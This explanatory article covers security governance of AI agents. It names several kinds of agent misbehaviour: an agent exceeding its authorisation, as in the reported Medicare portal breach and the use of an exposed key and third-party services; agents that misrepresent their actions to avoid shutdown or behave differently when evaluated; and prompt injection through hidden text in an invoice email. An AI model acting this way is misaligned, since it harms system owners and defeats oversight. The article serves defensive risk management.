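# How chief information security officers manage the risk of AI agents they cannot observe

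## What is a chief information security officer's job when a company uses AI agents?

A chief information security officer (CISO) is the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems and data. The CISO's team decides who may log in to what, watches for break-ins, leads the response when one happens and reports to the board on how exposed the company is. Many CISOs answer to the chief information officer (CIO), who runs the company's technology, and some answer to the chief executive. CISOs have less authority than their title suggests. The finance director owns the payments process and the head of sales owns the customer database, so the CISO mostly sets rules and gives advice about risks that other managers run.

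Companies now also use AI agents, software in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through other programs to reach a goal. Agents log in, read data, send messages and sometimes move money. Much of the work of securing them is familiar, but a security team may not know that a particular agent exists, or may be unable to establish afterwards what it did and on whose authority.

### The risk cycle

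Security teams work in a cycle. They identify risks, assess how serious each one is, treat the most serious, and monitor the results. Because staff and systems keep changing, monitoring turns up new risks, and the team starts again.

The usual way to assess a risk is to multiply its likelihood by the loss it would cause. Suppose a company's accounts department runs an invoice agent, which reads suppliers' emails, checks invoices and makes payments. The security team estimates a 20% chance each year that a fraudster will trick the agent into making a large false payment, which would cost the company £400,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × £400,000, or £80,000 a year.

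The company then has four ways to treat the risk. It can avoid the risk by not letting the agent make payments. It can reduce the risk with a control, such as a rule that the agent may pay only into accounts already on file. If that rule costs £15,000 a year to run and cuts the likelihood to 5%, the expected loss falls to £20,000, which makes the rule worth its cost. The company can also transfer part of the loss to an insurer. With a policy that covers everything above the first £100,000, its own expected loss drops to 0.05 × £100,000, or £5,000 a year, plus the premium. Finally, it can accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after it has applied its controls. In a well-run company, a named manager signs for the residual risk.

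The method has weaknesses that predate AI. A 1% annual chance of losing £8 million also comes to £80,000 a year, but for a small firm it is much worse than the first case because one bad year could end the business. The likelihoods are also often guesses. Insurers have decades of records on fire and theft but very little on invoice agents. The calculation also leaves out the risk from any agent that nobody has listed.

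### What an agent consists of

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* jointly with five other government agencies: the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guidance describes an agent as a combination of a model, tools, outside data, memory and a planning process.

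The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. In the invoice agent, it interprets the emails and picks the next step. The tools are the other programs the agent can operate, here the mailbox, the accounting system and the payment system. The data are whatever the agent looks up as it works, such as purchase orders. Memory holds notes from earlier steps and earlier jobs, such as which suppliers bill monthly and which leave out the order number. The plan is the sequence of steps towards the goal, which the agent works out and can revise as it goes. A chatbot that drafts a reply for a person to send has a model and perhaps some of the other parts, but an agent sends the reply itself.

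### One payment, step by step

A clerk in accounts instructs the invoice agent to pay supplier invoices that match a purchase order, up to £10,000 each. On Tuesday a paper supplier emails an invoice for £4,180, and the email triggers the agent.

The agent's program first makes a model call. It combines the clerk's instruction, the email, some notes from memory and a list of available tools into one long text, and sends this to the model, which typically runs on an outside vendor's computers. The model can only send text back, in this case a request to look up purchase order 7731.

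The program recognises the request and carries it out. A request like this from an agent to another program, such as to read a file or send a payment, is called a tool call. Many agents make their tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data, which the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. A small program called an MCP server lists and describes the operations an agent can perform in the accounting system, and passes the agent's requests to that system in a fixed format. Without such a standard, developers have to write a separate connector for every pairing of agent and tool. MCP lets an employee connect an agent to a company system quickly and with little help, which makes it harder to keep a list of what is connected.

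The accounting system returns the order, and the program passes it to the model in a new call. The amounts match. This time the model writes a request to pay £4,180.

The payment system requires a credential with each request, such as a password, key or token that proves identity and grants access. The agent's program attaches one, which might be a token the company issued to the agent or the clerk's own credential. The payment system checks that the credential is valid and covers this kind of payment, but it cannot check why the agent made the request.

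The payment goes through. The agent receives a confirmation number, writes it to memory and thanks the supplier. Each system involved may record what happened in its log. The payment system's log typically shows the amount, destination, time and credential.

Now suppose the email is a forgery, and below the invoice the fraudster has written, in white type on a white background, that the supplier has changed banks and the account details should be updated before paying. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions hidden in its material and follows them as if they came from its user. It works because the model receives the clerk's instruction and the fraudster's in the same stream of text. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, often successfully, but nothing in the format guarantees that a model will ignore them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its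 partners give a similar example, in which a phishing email leads an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software.

Once the model acts on the injected line, the outcome depends on what the agent's credential allows. If the agent can edit suppliers' bank details as well as pay, the company loses the money. Security teams have long used the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. If the credential allowed payments only to accounts already on file, the fraudulent payment would be refused. The company could still overpay a real supplier who pads a bill.

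### Why agents fit neither the rules for software nor the rules for staff

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, six agencies in all, want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks because AI systems are still IT systems and face many of the same threats. However, they note in the same guidance that governance designed for people does not always work for agents. Rules designed for software do not fully fit them either.

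A company normally tests a program, approves it and then relies on it to keep working the same way. Agents, however, can respond to identical prompts with different actions. The agencies attribute this to randomness in the model, differences in the other text it receives, and changes in the systems around it. Testing can therefore only estimate how often an agent will make mistakes. If the invoice agent handles 300 test invoices without a mistake, the usual statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) puts its true error rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. At 2,000 invoices a month, that could still mean up to 20 wrong payments. This estimate holds only if next month's invoices resemble the test set, and fraudsters will deliberately submit some that do not. The agencies add that agents may behave differently while being evaluated, which makes the test less reliable still.

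Software rules also assume that somebody central reviews a system before people use it. *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026), by the research firm Gartner, reports that departments outside central IT already develop 15.3% of technology solutions on average, and that 80% of technology executives expect AI to increase that figure by 2030. Reviews can also be too slow for the work. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes a study in which the cloud provider AWS interviewed 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some of those organisations still put work that takes days through review processes built for six-month IT programmes. Some teams stop asking for approval when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it.

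The AWS researchers suggest treating an agent somewhat like a new member of staff. They advise requiring human approval of its actions at first and giving it more freedom as it proves reliable, "like probation for a new hire". This is sensible advice about pace, and AWS has no obvious commercial interest in urging caution, since it sells the computing that agents run on. The comparison has limits, though, because a vendor can replace the model inside an agent with a newer version overnight, after the company has come to trust the old one. The researchers also want security limits to sit outside the agent because, in a warning Markovic quotes, agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules".

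Agents are also harder to supervise. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. For example, an agent that makes one tool call every two seconds makes 14,400 in an eight-hour day. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each call can check 960 in that time, so the company would need fifteen reviewers for one agent.

Unlike staff, an agent often works with somebody else's login. A junior employee who isn't allowed to approve payments can ask an agent that is, and the payment system will receive only the agent's valid credential. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little access gets a trusted program with more access to act for them. In the agencies' example, a user outside the privileged IT group asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs.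 The agent's permissions allow both, so it installs the patch and deletes logs that an investigator would want.

Some agents also start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, without having to ask for help as an employee would. A sub-agent can start work without the contract, manager or login that a new colleague would have, and it can finish and shut down before anyone has recorded it.

### The five risk categories

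The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners sort the risks of agents under five headings.

- Privilege risks arise from how much an agent can reach, as when an attacker compromises one minor tool of a procurement agent and inherits its power to change contracts and approve payments.
- Design and configuration risks arise from how people put the system together, for instance so that it checks permissions once at start-up and goes on honouring them after they should have lapsed.
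- Behaviour risks arise when the agent itself acts in ways nobody intended, whether through manipulation by an attacker or through a shortcut such as turning off security updates to keep a server running without a reboot.
- Structural risks arise from the connections among agents and tools, through which one agent's invented answer can become the next one's input and a small fault can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when a decision passes through several agents and fragmentary logs, so that nobody can work out which component or person caused the result; the agencies place their remarks on visibility here.

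The categories overlap. The agencies put the procurement case under privilege, but it also involves accountability, because the attacker's actions appear in the logs under a trusted agent's name and look legitimate. The list is most useful to a CISO in the first step of the cycle, identifying risks. It helps less with the second step, because the agencies illustrate each category with an invented scenario and don't estimate how likely any of them is.

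Their advice on treating risk is stricter than many companies will like. They advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never granting them broad access, and considering whether a simpler solution, or dropping a low-value process, would carry less risk. An agent that pays invoices on its own is hard to reconcile with that advice.

### How widely companies use agents

Companies are adopting agents anyway. In a survey that Gartner summarised on 31 August 2026, 37% of respondents had already deployed AI agents and another 34% planned to do so within twelve months. If those plans hold, about seven in ten will have deployed them by late summer 2027. Gartner's *2027 CIO Agenda Preview* reports that the survey covered more than 2,000 CIOs and technology executives.

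The figure probably describes large organisations better than companies in general. The ONS, Britain's official statistics office, found in June 2026 that about 35% of UK businesses with ten or more employees used AI of any kind. It published no separate count of agents. Its statisticians say surveys of senior executives give much higher figures (71% of UK firms in one case), partly because executives answer for the whole firm and partly because larger firms adopt more. Larger businesses were also much more likely to say they were unsure how extensively they used AI.

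## What about an AI agent can a security team fail to see?

Businesses that told the ONS they were unsure how extensively they used AI may well have no list of their agents. A list would be a start, but visibility into an agent means knowing six things: that it exists, who owns it and whose authority it uses, what it can reach, what it did, why it did it, and what followed. A security team can know some of these and not others. For example, it might have the invoice agent on its list, with a named owner and complete payment records, and still be unable to explain why the agent paid a particular bill.

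### Six things that can stay hidden

A security team can fail to see that an agent exists because an employee can set one up without asking anyone. New software used to need a server, an administrator or at least a purchase order, any of which could alert the security team. Now a clerk in accounts can subscribe to an online AI service and use existing logins to connect it to the mailbox and the accounting system through MCP. Apart from that connection, the only trace may be £20 a month on an expenses claim. An agent that runs without the security team's knowledge is called a shadow agent. Agents are even harder to count when they create sub-agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) noted that the field lacked methods for determining when an agent had done so.

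Agents tend to lose their owners without anyone noticing. The clerk who set up the invoice agent moves to another department, and the agent goes on reading the same mailbox every morning with nobody responsible for it. The agent's authority is harder to see when it logs in as the clerk, because the payment system then records the clerk as the payer. If the invoice agent shares a key with two other agents, the logs show which key was used but not which agent used it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that a thief who steals such a key can pass for a trusted agent. Delegation avoids the problems of borrowed logins and shared keys, because the agent acts under its own identity and the system also records the person it acts for.

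Security teams have difficulty establishing what an agent can reach because its permissions sit in several systems, each with its own administrator. One administrator lets the invoice agent read the mailbox, another lets it edit supplier records and a third lets it make payments. Each permission looks reasonable alone, and no administrator's screen shows the combination that lets a forged invoice get paid. Logs are little help because they record only the permissions an agent uses, not all those it holds. The agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Such a bot can work normally for years without anyone noticing the extra access.

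A security team can fail to see what an agent did even when the company monitors it. In May 2026 guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners point to agents' speed, which outpaces human monitoring, and to their tools, which carry out many of their actions and may operate outside what the company monitors. Suppose the invoice agent sends each PDF to an outside service that extracts the text. The company's log shows the request and the returned text, but if the service also keeps a copy of the invoice or passes it to another firm, that happens on computers the company does not monitor. The agencies add that a compromised agent could use a tool to smuggle data out, and that a faulty tool could leak data by accident. They cover visibility in a single paragraph that doesn't estimate how often any of this happens, but the mechanism is plausible and applies to almost any agent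 with outside tools.

An agent's own account of its actions is not a reliable substitute for observing them. The agencies warn that an AI system may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, and it could also make an honest mistake. If the invoice agent reports that it has paid a bill, the bank statement is better evidence than the report, which is only text from a model.

Why the agent acted is the hardest of the six to establish. The company can keep the model's input and output text, but nobody can simply read a reason from the very large numerical calculation that connects them. Many models write out some reasoning before they act, which helps an investigator but may omit whatever actually determined the result. Replaying the task may not reveal the cause either, because the same invoice can produce a different action the next time. Chan and colleagues treat finding the cause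 as a separate problem, which they call explainability. They use "visibility" to cover where, why, how and by whom an agent is used, so "why" refers to the user's purpose. A CISO investigating a bad payment usually knows that purpose already and wants the cause.

A security team can miss the consequences of an agent's actions because they can appear late and in other people's systems. Suppose the forged email succeeds in changing the paper supplier's bank details. The supplier bills £4,180 every Tuesday and allows 30 days before chasing. By the time it complains, the agent has made five payments to the fraudster, worth £20,900, and each one looked normal in the company's records. Small errors spread over many transactions can go unnoticed for longer. An agent that misreads a discount and overpays each of 2,000 monthly invoices by £2 costs the company £4,000 a month, but no single payment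 looks odd enough to query. Chan and colleagues call such effects delayed and diffuse. They give the example of an agent that screens, interviews and hires staff, whose bias might become apparent only when someone compares a large number of its decisions.

### Where agents run

How much a company can see depends heavily on who operates the agent. Chan and colleagues call the operator the deployer. They note that the deployer can generally access all of the agent's outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. The invoice agent could run in at least five places, and the company is the deployer in only some of them.

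An AI agent could come built into online software the company buys. For example, the vendor of its accounting package might add an invoice agent in an update, and a manager might switch it on. The agent runs on the vendor's computers and uses data the vendor already holds, so no new connection crosses the company's network. The security team sees only the activity log the vendor chooses to provide.

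On an employee's computer, by contrast, the company owns the machine and can in principle see which programs run, which files they open and which sites they contact. But the agent uses the payment system through the clerk's own logged-in session, so its actions there look like the clerk's, only unusually fast.

A security team can easily overlook an agent that began as an automation script, because the company already knows about the script. For example, a script might have copied invoices from the mailbox into the accounting system every night since 2019. A developer then replaces its fixed matching rules with a call to a model and lets the model choose the next step. The script keeps its old name, schedule and credential, and the inventory still describes it as the simple program that passed a review seven years ago.

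If the company outsources its bookkeeping, the bookkeeping firm may run an agent on its own systems and give it the login that the company issued for the firm's staff. The company sees that login being used for the firm's usual work. Unless the contract requires the firm to disclose its agents, the company may have no right to know about them.

Finally, an agent may belong to an outsider and act on the company's systems from the internet. A paper supplier's agent might submit invoices through the company's web portal and follow up on late payments. The company didn't choose this agent and can't inspect it. The company has the portal's logs, but the agent may look like any other visitor in them.

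### One payment in four records

Even when the company built the invoice agent itself, the easiest of these cases, the evidence of one payment is spread across several records. The table follows the genuine £4,180 invoice on Tuesday morning, assuming the agent uses the clerk's credential. Each record's contents depend on the product and its settings.

| System | What its record typically contains | What the record lacks |
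|---|---|---|
| Email server | 09:14:02, message arrives from the paper supplier and passes the sender checks; 09:14:05, the clerk's account opens it | Whether a person or an agent opened the message, and what came of it |
| Login system | 09:14:06, the clerk's account receives a token for the accounting and payment systems, valid for one hour | What anyone did with the token |
| Model provider | 09:14:08 to 09:14:15, three requests under the company's key, with their length and perhaps, for a limited period, their text | Which employee the agent was working for, and whether the payment went through |
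| Payment system | 09:14:12, £4,180 to the supplier's account, on the clerk's credential | The email, the check against the purchase order, and any sign of an agent |

All four records are accurate, but none connects the payment to the email that prompted it, so an investigator has to match the records by time and amount. That works when few invoices are arriving. At the end of the month, 400 might arrive within half an hour, or one every four and a half seconds. The agent takes 13 seconds to process each, so it has about three in progress at any moment, and the timestamps alone no longer show which model request led to which payment.

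The forged invoice leaves nearly the same trail. The payment system records a different destination account, and the accounting system may record a change of bank details under the clerk's credential, which is a routine change for clerks to make. The email server may still hold the message, including the hidden line in white text. Outside the company, only the model provider had both that line and the model's response to it, and the provider may not have kept a copy. The agent's own program handled every step and could have recorded them all in one place if its developers had built it to do so.

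### Four ways a record can fail

A security team that cannot reconstruct a payment may be facing any of four problems, which need different remedies.

A security team may be unable to see what an agent did because nobody recorded it. The agent's program may discard the text of its model calls to save on storage costs or because the text contains personal data. Chan and colleagues note that a deployer may decline to store inputs to protect users' privacy. That is a reasonable motive, but investigators cannot recover discarded text later, so the company has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong.

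In other cases the record exists, but nobody has read it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe agents' logs as very large, and often repetitive, loosely structured or irrelevant to oversight. If the invoice agent writes 40 entries for each invoice, it produces 80,000 a month, and the one that matters looks much like the rest. The company needs software or staff to go through the entries, since more storage would only increase the number left unread.

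A security team can also read a complete record closely and still not learn who was responsible. This happens with the clerk's login and with the key that three agents share. Better analysis rarely helps because the system never received that information, so the company has to change how its agents log in.

Outside firms, such as the software vendor, the model provider or the bookkeeping firm, hold some records that the company does not. To get them, the company depends on its contract, the other firm's goodwill and timing. If the model provider deletes the text of requests after 30 days, and the paper supplier takes six weeks to complain, the text will be gone before the company asks for it.

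Solving all four problems would give a CISO operational visibility, meaning a reliable view of what the company's agents are doing and have done. Boards and auditors usually also want assurance, which is evidence that the controls work and will keep working. A dashboard showing 2,000 correct payments last month is not evidence that the agent would reject a forged request to change bank details, because it may not have received one.

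### Three early remedies

Chan and colleagues presented their paper at an academic conference in June 2024, when agents still struggled with simple tasks. They set out three kinds of measure that later researchers have had to address in some form.

An agent identifier shows the other party that an AI agent is involved, and which one. If the invoice agent attached an identifier to its payment requests, the payment system could record the agent as well as the clerk. With real-time monitoring, the deployer analyses an agent's activity as it happens and can step in before a payment leaves. Activity logs can be reviewed later, which makes them suited to harms that build up slowly, like the £2 overpayments. An identifier mainly helps a security team establish an agent's existence and authority, while monitoring and logs help it see what the agent did and what followed. None of the three reveals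 why a model chose one action over another.

The paper calls for further study of all three measures and does not press for immediate adoption. The more revealing versions of each measure are also more intrusive, and the paper raises concerns about privacy and about giving power to the companies that would hold the data. The measures also depend on the deployer's cooperation. A company can require identifiers and logs for agents it builds or buys, but it has much less leverage over an agent that a stranger operates.

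Chan and colleagues also argued that visibility matters for agents that an organisation develops and uses only internally. In June 2026, such an agent got into an Australian government system.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the government agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics through an online portal. During internal training and evaluation, the AI company OpenAI asked a model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model had difficulty finding the figures and took actions that OpenAI had not authorised.

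Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare between about 4 and 5 am Australian eastern time on 19 June. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page. It read internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

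The agent needed no private account or password, so a login system would have had nothing to record. If the portal kept ordinary web logs, they might have contained the agent's requests, but as traffic to a public page. That traffic would not necessarily show that the visitor was an AI agent, that it belonged to OpenAI or that it was looking for spending on skin medicines. OpenAI had the records that could show these things but hadn't read them.

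OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and evaluation activity after another incident in July, involving the AI company Hugging Face. Information Age reports that the review covered billions of runs, and that OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare access by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell Services Australia. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed an address the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until a daily check of the inbox at 2.12 p.m. the next day, twelve weeks after the breach.

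The agency's CISO, Garrett McDonald, first warned other technology executives on 14 September, and his team confirmed the vulnerability on the 15th. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the public learned of the breach later still, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it at the United Nations on 23 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

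OpenAI's account of the breach also changed. In its email of 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of the month, Gibson was listing credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. A CISO would normally replace any password or key that an intruder might have seen, but an agency that relied on the email could have left them in use.

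OpenAI's review found activity at other Australian sites that was less clearly misuse. At the Victorian health department, its agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system. Queries made with a valid key usually look normal in the logs, and OpenAI says it is unclear how accessible the information was meant to be. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents fetched statistics through third-party browsing and download services. Such requests can appear in a website's logs under the intermediary's name, leaving the site's owner unable to trace them to the agent.

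The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the Medicare breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. There may have been earlier ones, since this case came to light only because OpenAI searched its own records and reported what it found. The official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, mentions later disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic of comparable incidents outside Australia. It concludes that AI developers have the greatest visibility of how their models behave, and that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. It also finds that the government had designed and tested its incident procedures for malicious attacks, and that they were not suited to recognising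 a novel incident of this kind.

The review recommends that the government consider making AI companies report such incidents within a set time. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), but this one commits it only to considering a rule. A deadline would have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's finding and its email, but not the 54 days before that, when OpenAI did not know about the incident. Real-time monitoring at OpenAI might have caught the agent that morning. An identifier on the agent's requests could have put OpenAI's name in the portal's logs in June, although somebody at Services Australia would still have had to check them. The agency could have found and fixed the flaw in its own server without knowing about the agent.

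## How much do companies fail to see, and can the surveys be trusted?

More than a dozen surveys published in 2026 asked security and technology staff about AI agents or other AI tools at their companies. The share of companies reporting an incident that involved an agent ranges from 47% in one survey to 95% in another. Security vendors paid for most of these surveys, and many of those vendors sell a remedy for the problem they asked about.

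### Four measures of incidents

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, surveyed IT and security professionals for Token Security, which sells software that finds agents and controls their access. It had already run a similar survey for Zenity, another seller of agent security, and *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) gives the results. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the main findings of a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the results of a survey by Trellix, also a security company, which asked CISOs about insider incidents, meaning those that involve people or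 programs with legitimate access.

| Survey | Respondents | Date | Event counted | Companies reporting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | Fieldwork September and November 2025 | Security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token | 418 IT and security professionals | Fieldwork January 2026 | Incident related to an AI agent in the past year | 65% |
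| EMA for Cequence, in Mascellino | 202 IT and security decision-makers | Reported September 2026 | Agent acting outside its intended scope, including near misses | 65% |
| Trellix, in Pogorelec | 600 CISOs | Reported October 2026 | Insider incident linked to an AI agent or other autonomous system in the past year | 95% |

### Why the rates run from 47% to 95%

Chance does not explain the spread. The Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys had similar sample sizes and took place within a few months of each other, but their results differ by 18 percentage points. Random variation between samples of that size would rarely exceed 7 points.

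The surveys counted different events. If a forged email led the invoice agent to try to change a supplier's bank details and the accounting system blocked the change, EMA would count a near miss, but a respondent to the Zenity survey might not call it a security incident. More of Zenity's respondents had seen agents exceed their permissions (53%) than had seen an incident (47%), so some evidently did not count exceeded permissions as an incident. Near misses account for 36 percentage points of EMA's 65%. If EMA had counted only cases with a measurable impact, its rate would have been 29%, the lowest of the four. According to the technology news site TechInformed, EMA's report does not break down those impacts by type or severity, so they may vary a great deal.

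Trellix used the broadest definition, which would presumably include a clerk deliberately having the invoice agent pay a friend, even though the clerk was to blame. Among the 587 companies that reported any insider incident, AI or other autonomous systems accounted for 28% of incidents on average, carelessness by trusted people for 43%, and deliberate abuse by them for 29%. The 28% is compatible with the 95% because a company needs only one linked incident to be included. If each incident has a 28% chance of involving an agent, a company with nine incidents in a year has a 95% chance of at least one that involves an agent (1 − 0.72⁹). Nine is plausible for a large company. The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, studied 354 organisations that had suffered material insider incidents, and Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem* reports that they averaged 13.8 incidents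 a year from negligence and mistakes alone. As Pogorelec points out, the 95% also doesn't show how many incidents were serious.

The number of agents also affects how likely a company is to have an incident. If each agent independently has a 5% chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with 12 agents has a 46% chance of at least one incident and a company with 60 has a 95% chance, even though every agent is equally safe. Trellix and EMA surveyed only larger companies, with about 1,000 employees or more, whereas the Cloud Security Alliance included organisations of various sizes.

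Some of the increase may be real, because companies were adding agents during the year between Zenity's survey and Trellix's. But the surveys also differed in their questions, respondents and sponsors, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the risk grew.

### How confident are security leaders?

Answers about confidence vary even more than incident rates. In the EMA survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed. In the Token survey, 68% had high confidence in their visibility into agents. Only 16% of Zenity's respondents were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents. In a survey for Strata Identity that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published in February, 84% doubted they could pass an audit of agents' behaviour or access controls. Most of this variation probably comes from the questions, since it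 is easier to feel confident about visibility in general than about passing an audit.

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and identities, surveyed 306 CISOs and other security executives and finalised the data in June 2026. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that 47% were confident they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could control what agents reach and 45% that they could authorise what individual agents do. Fewer than 30% strongly agreed with the statements. Okta gives the first statement as "I know where my agents are", but reports agreement with it as confidence in identifying *all* agents, which is a stronger claim.

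Okta's national comparisons are based on small samples. Okta reports that 74% of American respondents struggled with a lack of visibility into AI identities, compared with 48% of all respondents. Americans made up 14.1% of the sample, or about 43 people, so the 74% represents 32 people and has a margin of error of about 13 points.

The Cloud Security Alliance and Token consider the confidence of 68% of respondents false, because 82% of all respondents had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. At least half must have been in both groups (68 + 82 − 100 = 50). But a security team that searches for agents will usually find some, and finding them may be a good reason for its confidence. The 18% who found none include any companies that never looked. The discoveries are therefore better evidence that agents get into companies unnoticed than that confident teams are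 wrong. About 41% of respondents had found unknown agents more than once, which suggests that an occasional clean-up is not enough in many companies.

EMA's survey gives stronger reason to doubt respondents' confidence, because two of its questions concerned the same practice. While 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents were not over-privileged, only 33% gave new agents just the access their task required. At least 61% were therefore confident without using the most direct way to prevent excess access. Some may have relied on later reviews, since 38% granted broad access and checked it periodically.

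### The survey of 300 American CISOs

Companies often omit the source when they repeat the figure that none of 300 American CISOs claimed full visibility into AI. CloudEagle's *The AI You Can't See* (2026), for instance, attributes it only to "a recent benchmark survey" and recommends CloudEagle's own product. The figure comes from Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026). Pentera, which sells security testing, hired the research firm Global Surveyz to question 300 executives in December 2025 at US companies with at least 3,000 employees. The respondents held senior posts in IT and cybersecurity, so some were probably not CISOs.

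Pentera asked, "Do you have visibility into how many AI systems your organization is actually using?" 66% of respondents said they had limited visibility and that shadow AI (unapproved use of AI) was a known issue. Another 33% said their visibility was good but shadow AI was likely, and 1% said they had no visibility. Nobody chose "full visibility and no Shadow AI".

That last answer combines two claims, so a CISO who had found every AI system in the company, including ten that nobody had approved, could not truthfully choose it. The 0% result was almost guaranteed, because few careful executives would say that none of 3,000 employees uses an unapproved AI tool. The question also covers all AI systems, including chatbots, so we can learn little from it about agents in particular.

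The 66% figure is more informative. The share falls from 78% at companies with 3,000 to 4,999 employees to 57% at those with 10,000 or more, even though the largest companies had deployed AI more widely. Pentera suggests that large companies have better processes for tracking their systems, which seems likely.

### Incidents that nobody saw

Respondents can report only the incidents their company noticed. An agent broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026, but OpenAI and Services Australia could both have truthfully told a survey in July that they knew of no such break-in.

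EMA's wording allowed for undetected cases. Just over a third of its respondents reported no *known* case of an agent acting out of scope, and only 1% said they were unsure, according to TechInformed. Yet 47% of all respondents lacked an automated, central inventory of their agents, and 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. Unless every company with these weaknesses had already caught an agent acting out of scope, some of the others could not reliably rule it out.

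Missed incidents make the reported rates too low. If a company has two incidents in a year and an even chance of noticing each, it has a one in four chance of missing both and reporting none. Missed incidents also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents, and one notices eight while the other notices one. In a survey, the company with better monitoring appears to have eight times as many incidents. For the same reason, a rise in reported incidents from one year to the next could reflect better monitoring.

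Surveys of detection times have a similar problem, because they leave out incidents that companies haven't yet detected. Trellix's respondents reported taking about seven hours to detect an insider incident and another eight to respond. If a company detects nine incidents in seven hours each and a tenth in 54 days, the time OpenAI took to detect the Medicare breach, its true average is 136 hours, but it will report seven until it finds the tenth. The Ponemon Institute found that containing an insider incident took 67 days on average, over a hundred times Trellix's total of 15 hours. The two studies measured different things, since Ponemon's organisations had all had material incidents and containing an incident may take longer than responding to it. Still, Trellix's 15 hours probably describes the incidents that companies catch quickly.

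Companies also make errors because they confuse people with agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent From Human* (2026), a survey for the identity company Aembit, 68% of organisations could not clearly tell the two apart. Such a company is probably more likely to blame an employee for an agent's mistake than the reverse, because agents often use people's logins. Pogorelec (2026), in *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions*, describes a survey by the security company Palo Alto Networks in which 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access tokens.

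Missed and misattributed incidents lower the survey figures, and broad definitions raise them. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

### Who answers and who pays

These surveys generally rely on one person to answer for a whole company, and that person may not know what other departments run. In a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, which Splunk's owner Cisco published in October, 38% said their organisation had no clear ownership of AI monitoring. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 42% said their main difficulty in observing AI was that another team was responsible for it. In the same survey, 85% considered it important to see when AI systems make things up, but only 58% said their organisation could monitor this effectively. A CISO in such a company would be guessing at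 many of their survey answers.

The samples are not random either. Pentera recruited its executives by email from a business research panel. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that EMA's respondents all worked at organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, so their answers are a poor guide to other companies. The clearest example is Exabeam's *AI Is Helping Security Teams, but Agents Are Emerging as a Top Cybersecurity Concern* (2026), whose 134 respondents were visitors to the company's own stand at a London trade show. People who stop to talk to a vendor of threat detection presumably worry about threats more than most. Margins of error like those above account only for random sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger.

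Sponsors influence a survey by helping choose its questions, even when they don't alter any answers. Token and Zenity each paid for a survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Cloud Security Alliance, whose analysts interpreted the results, which gives some protection against doctored figures. Okta's three statements for CISOs correspond exactly to the three questions in the "blueprint" it offers customers for securing their agents.

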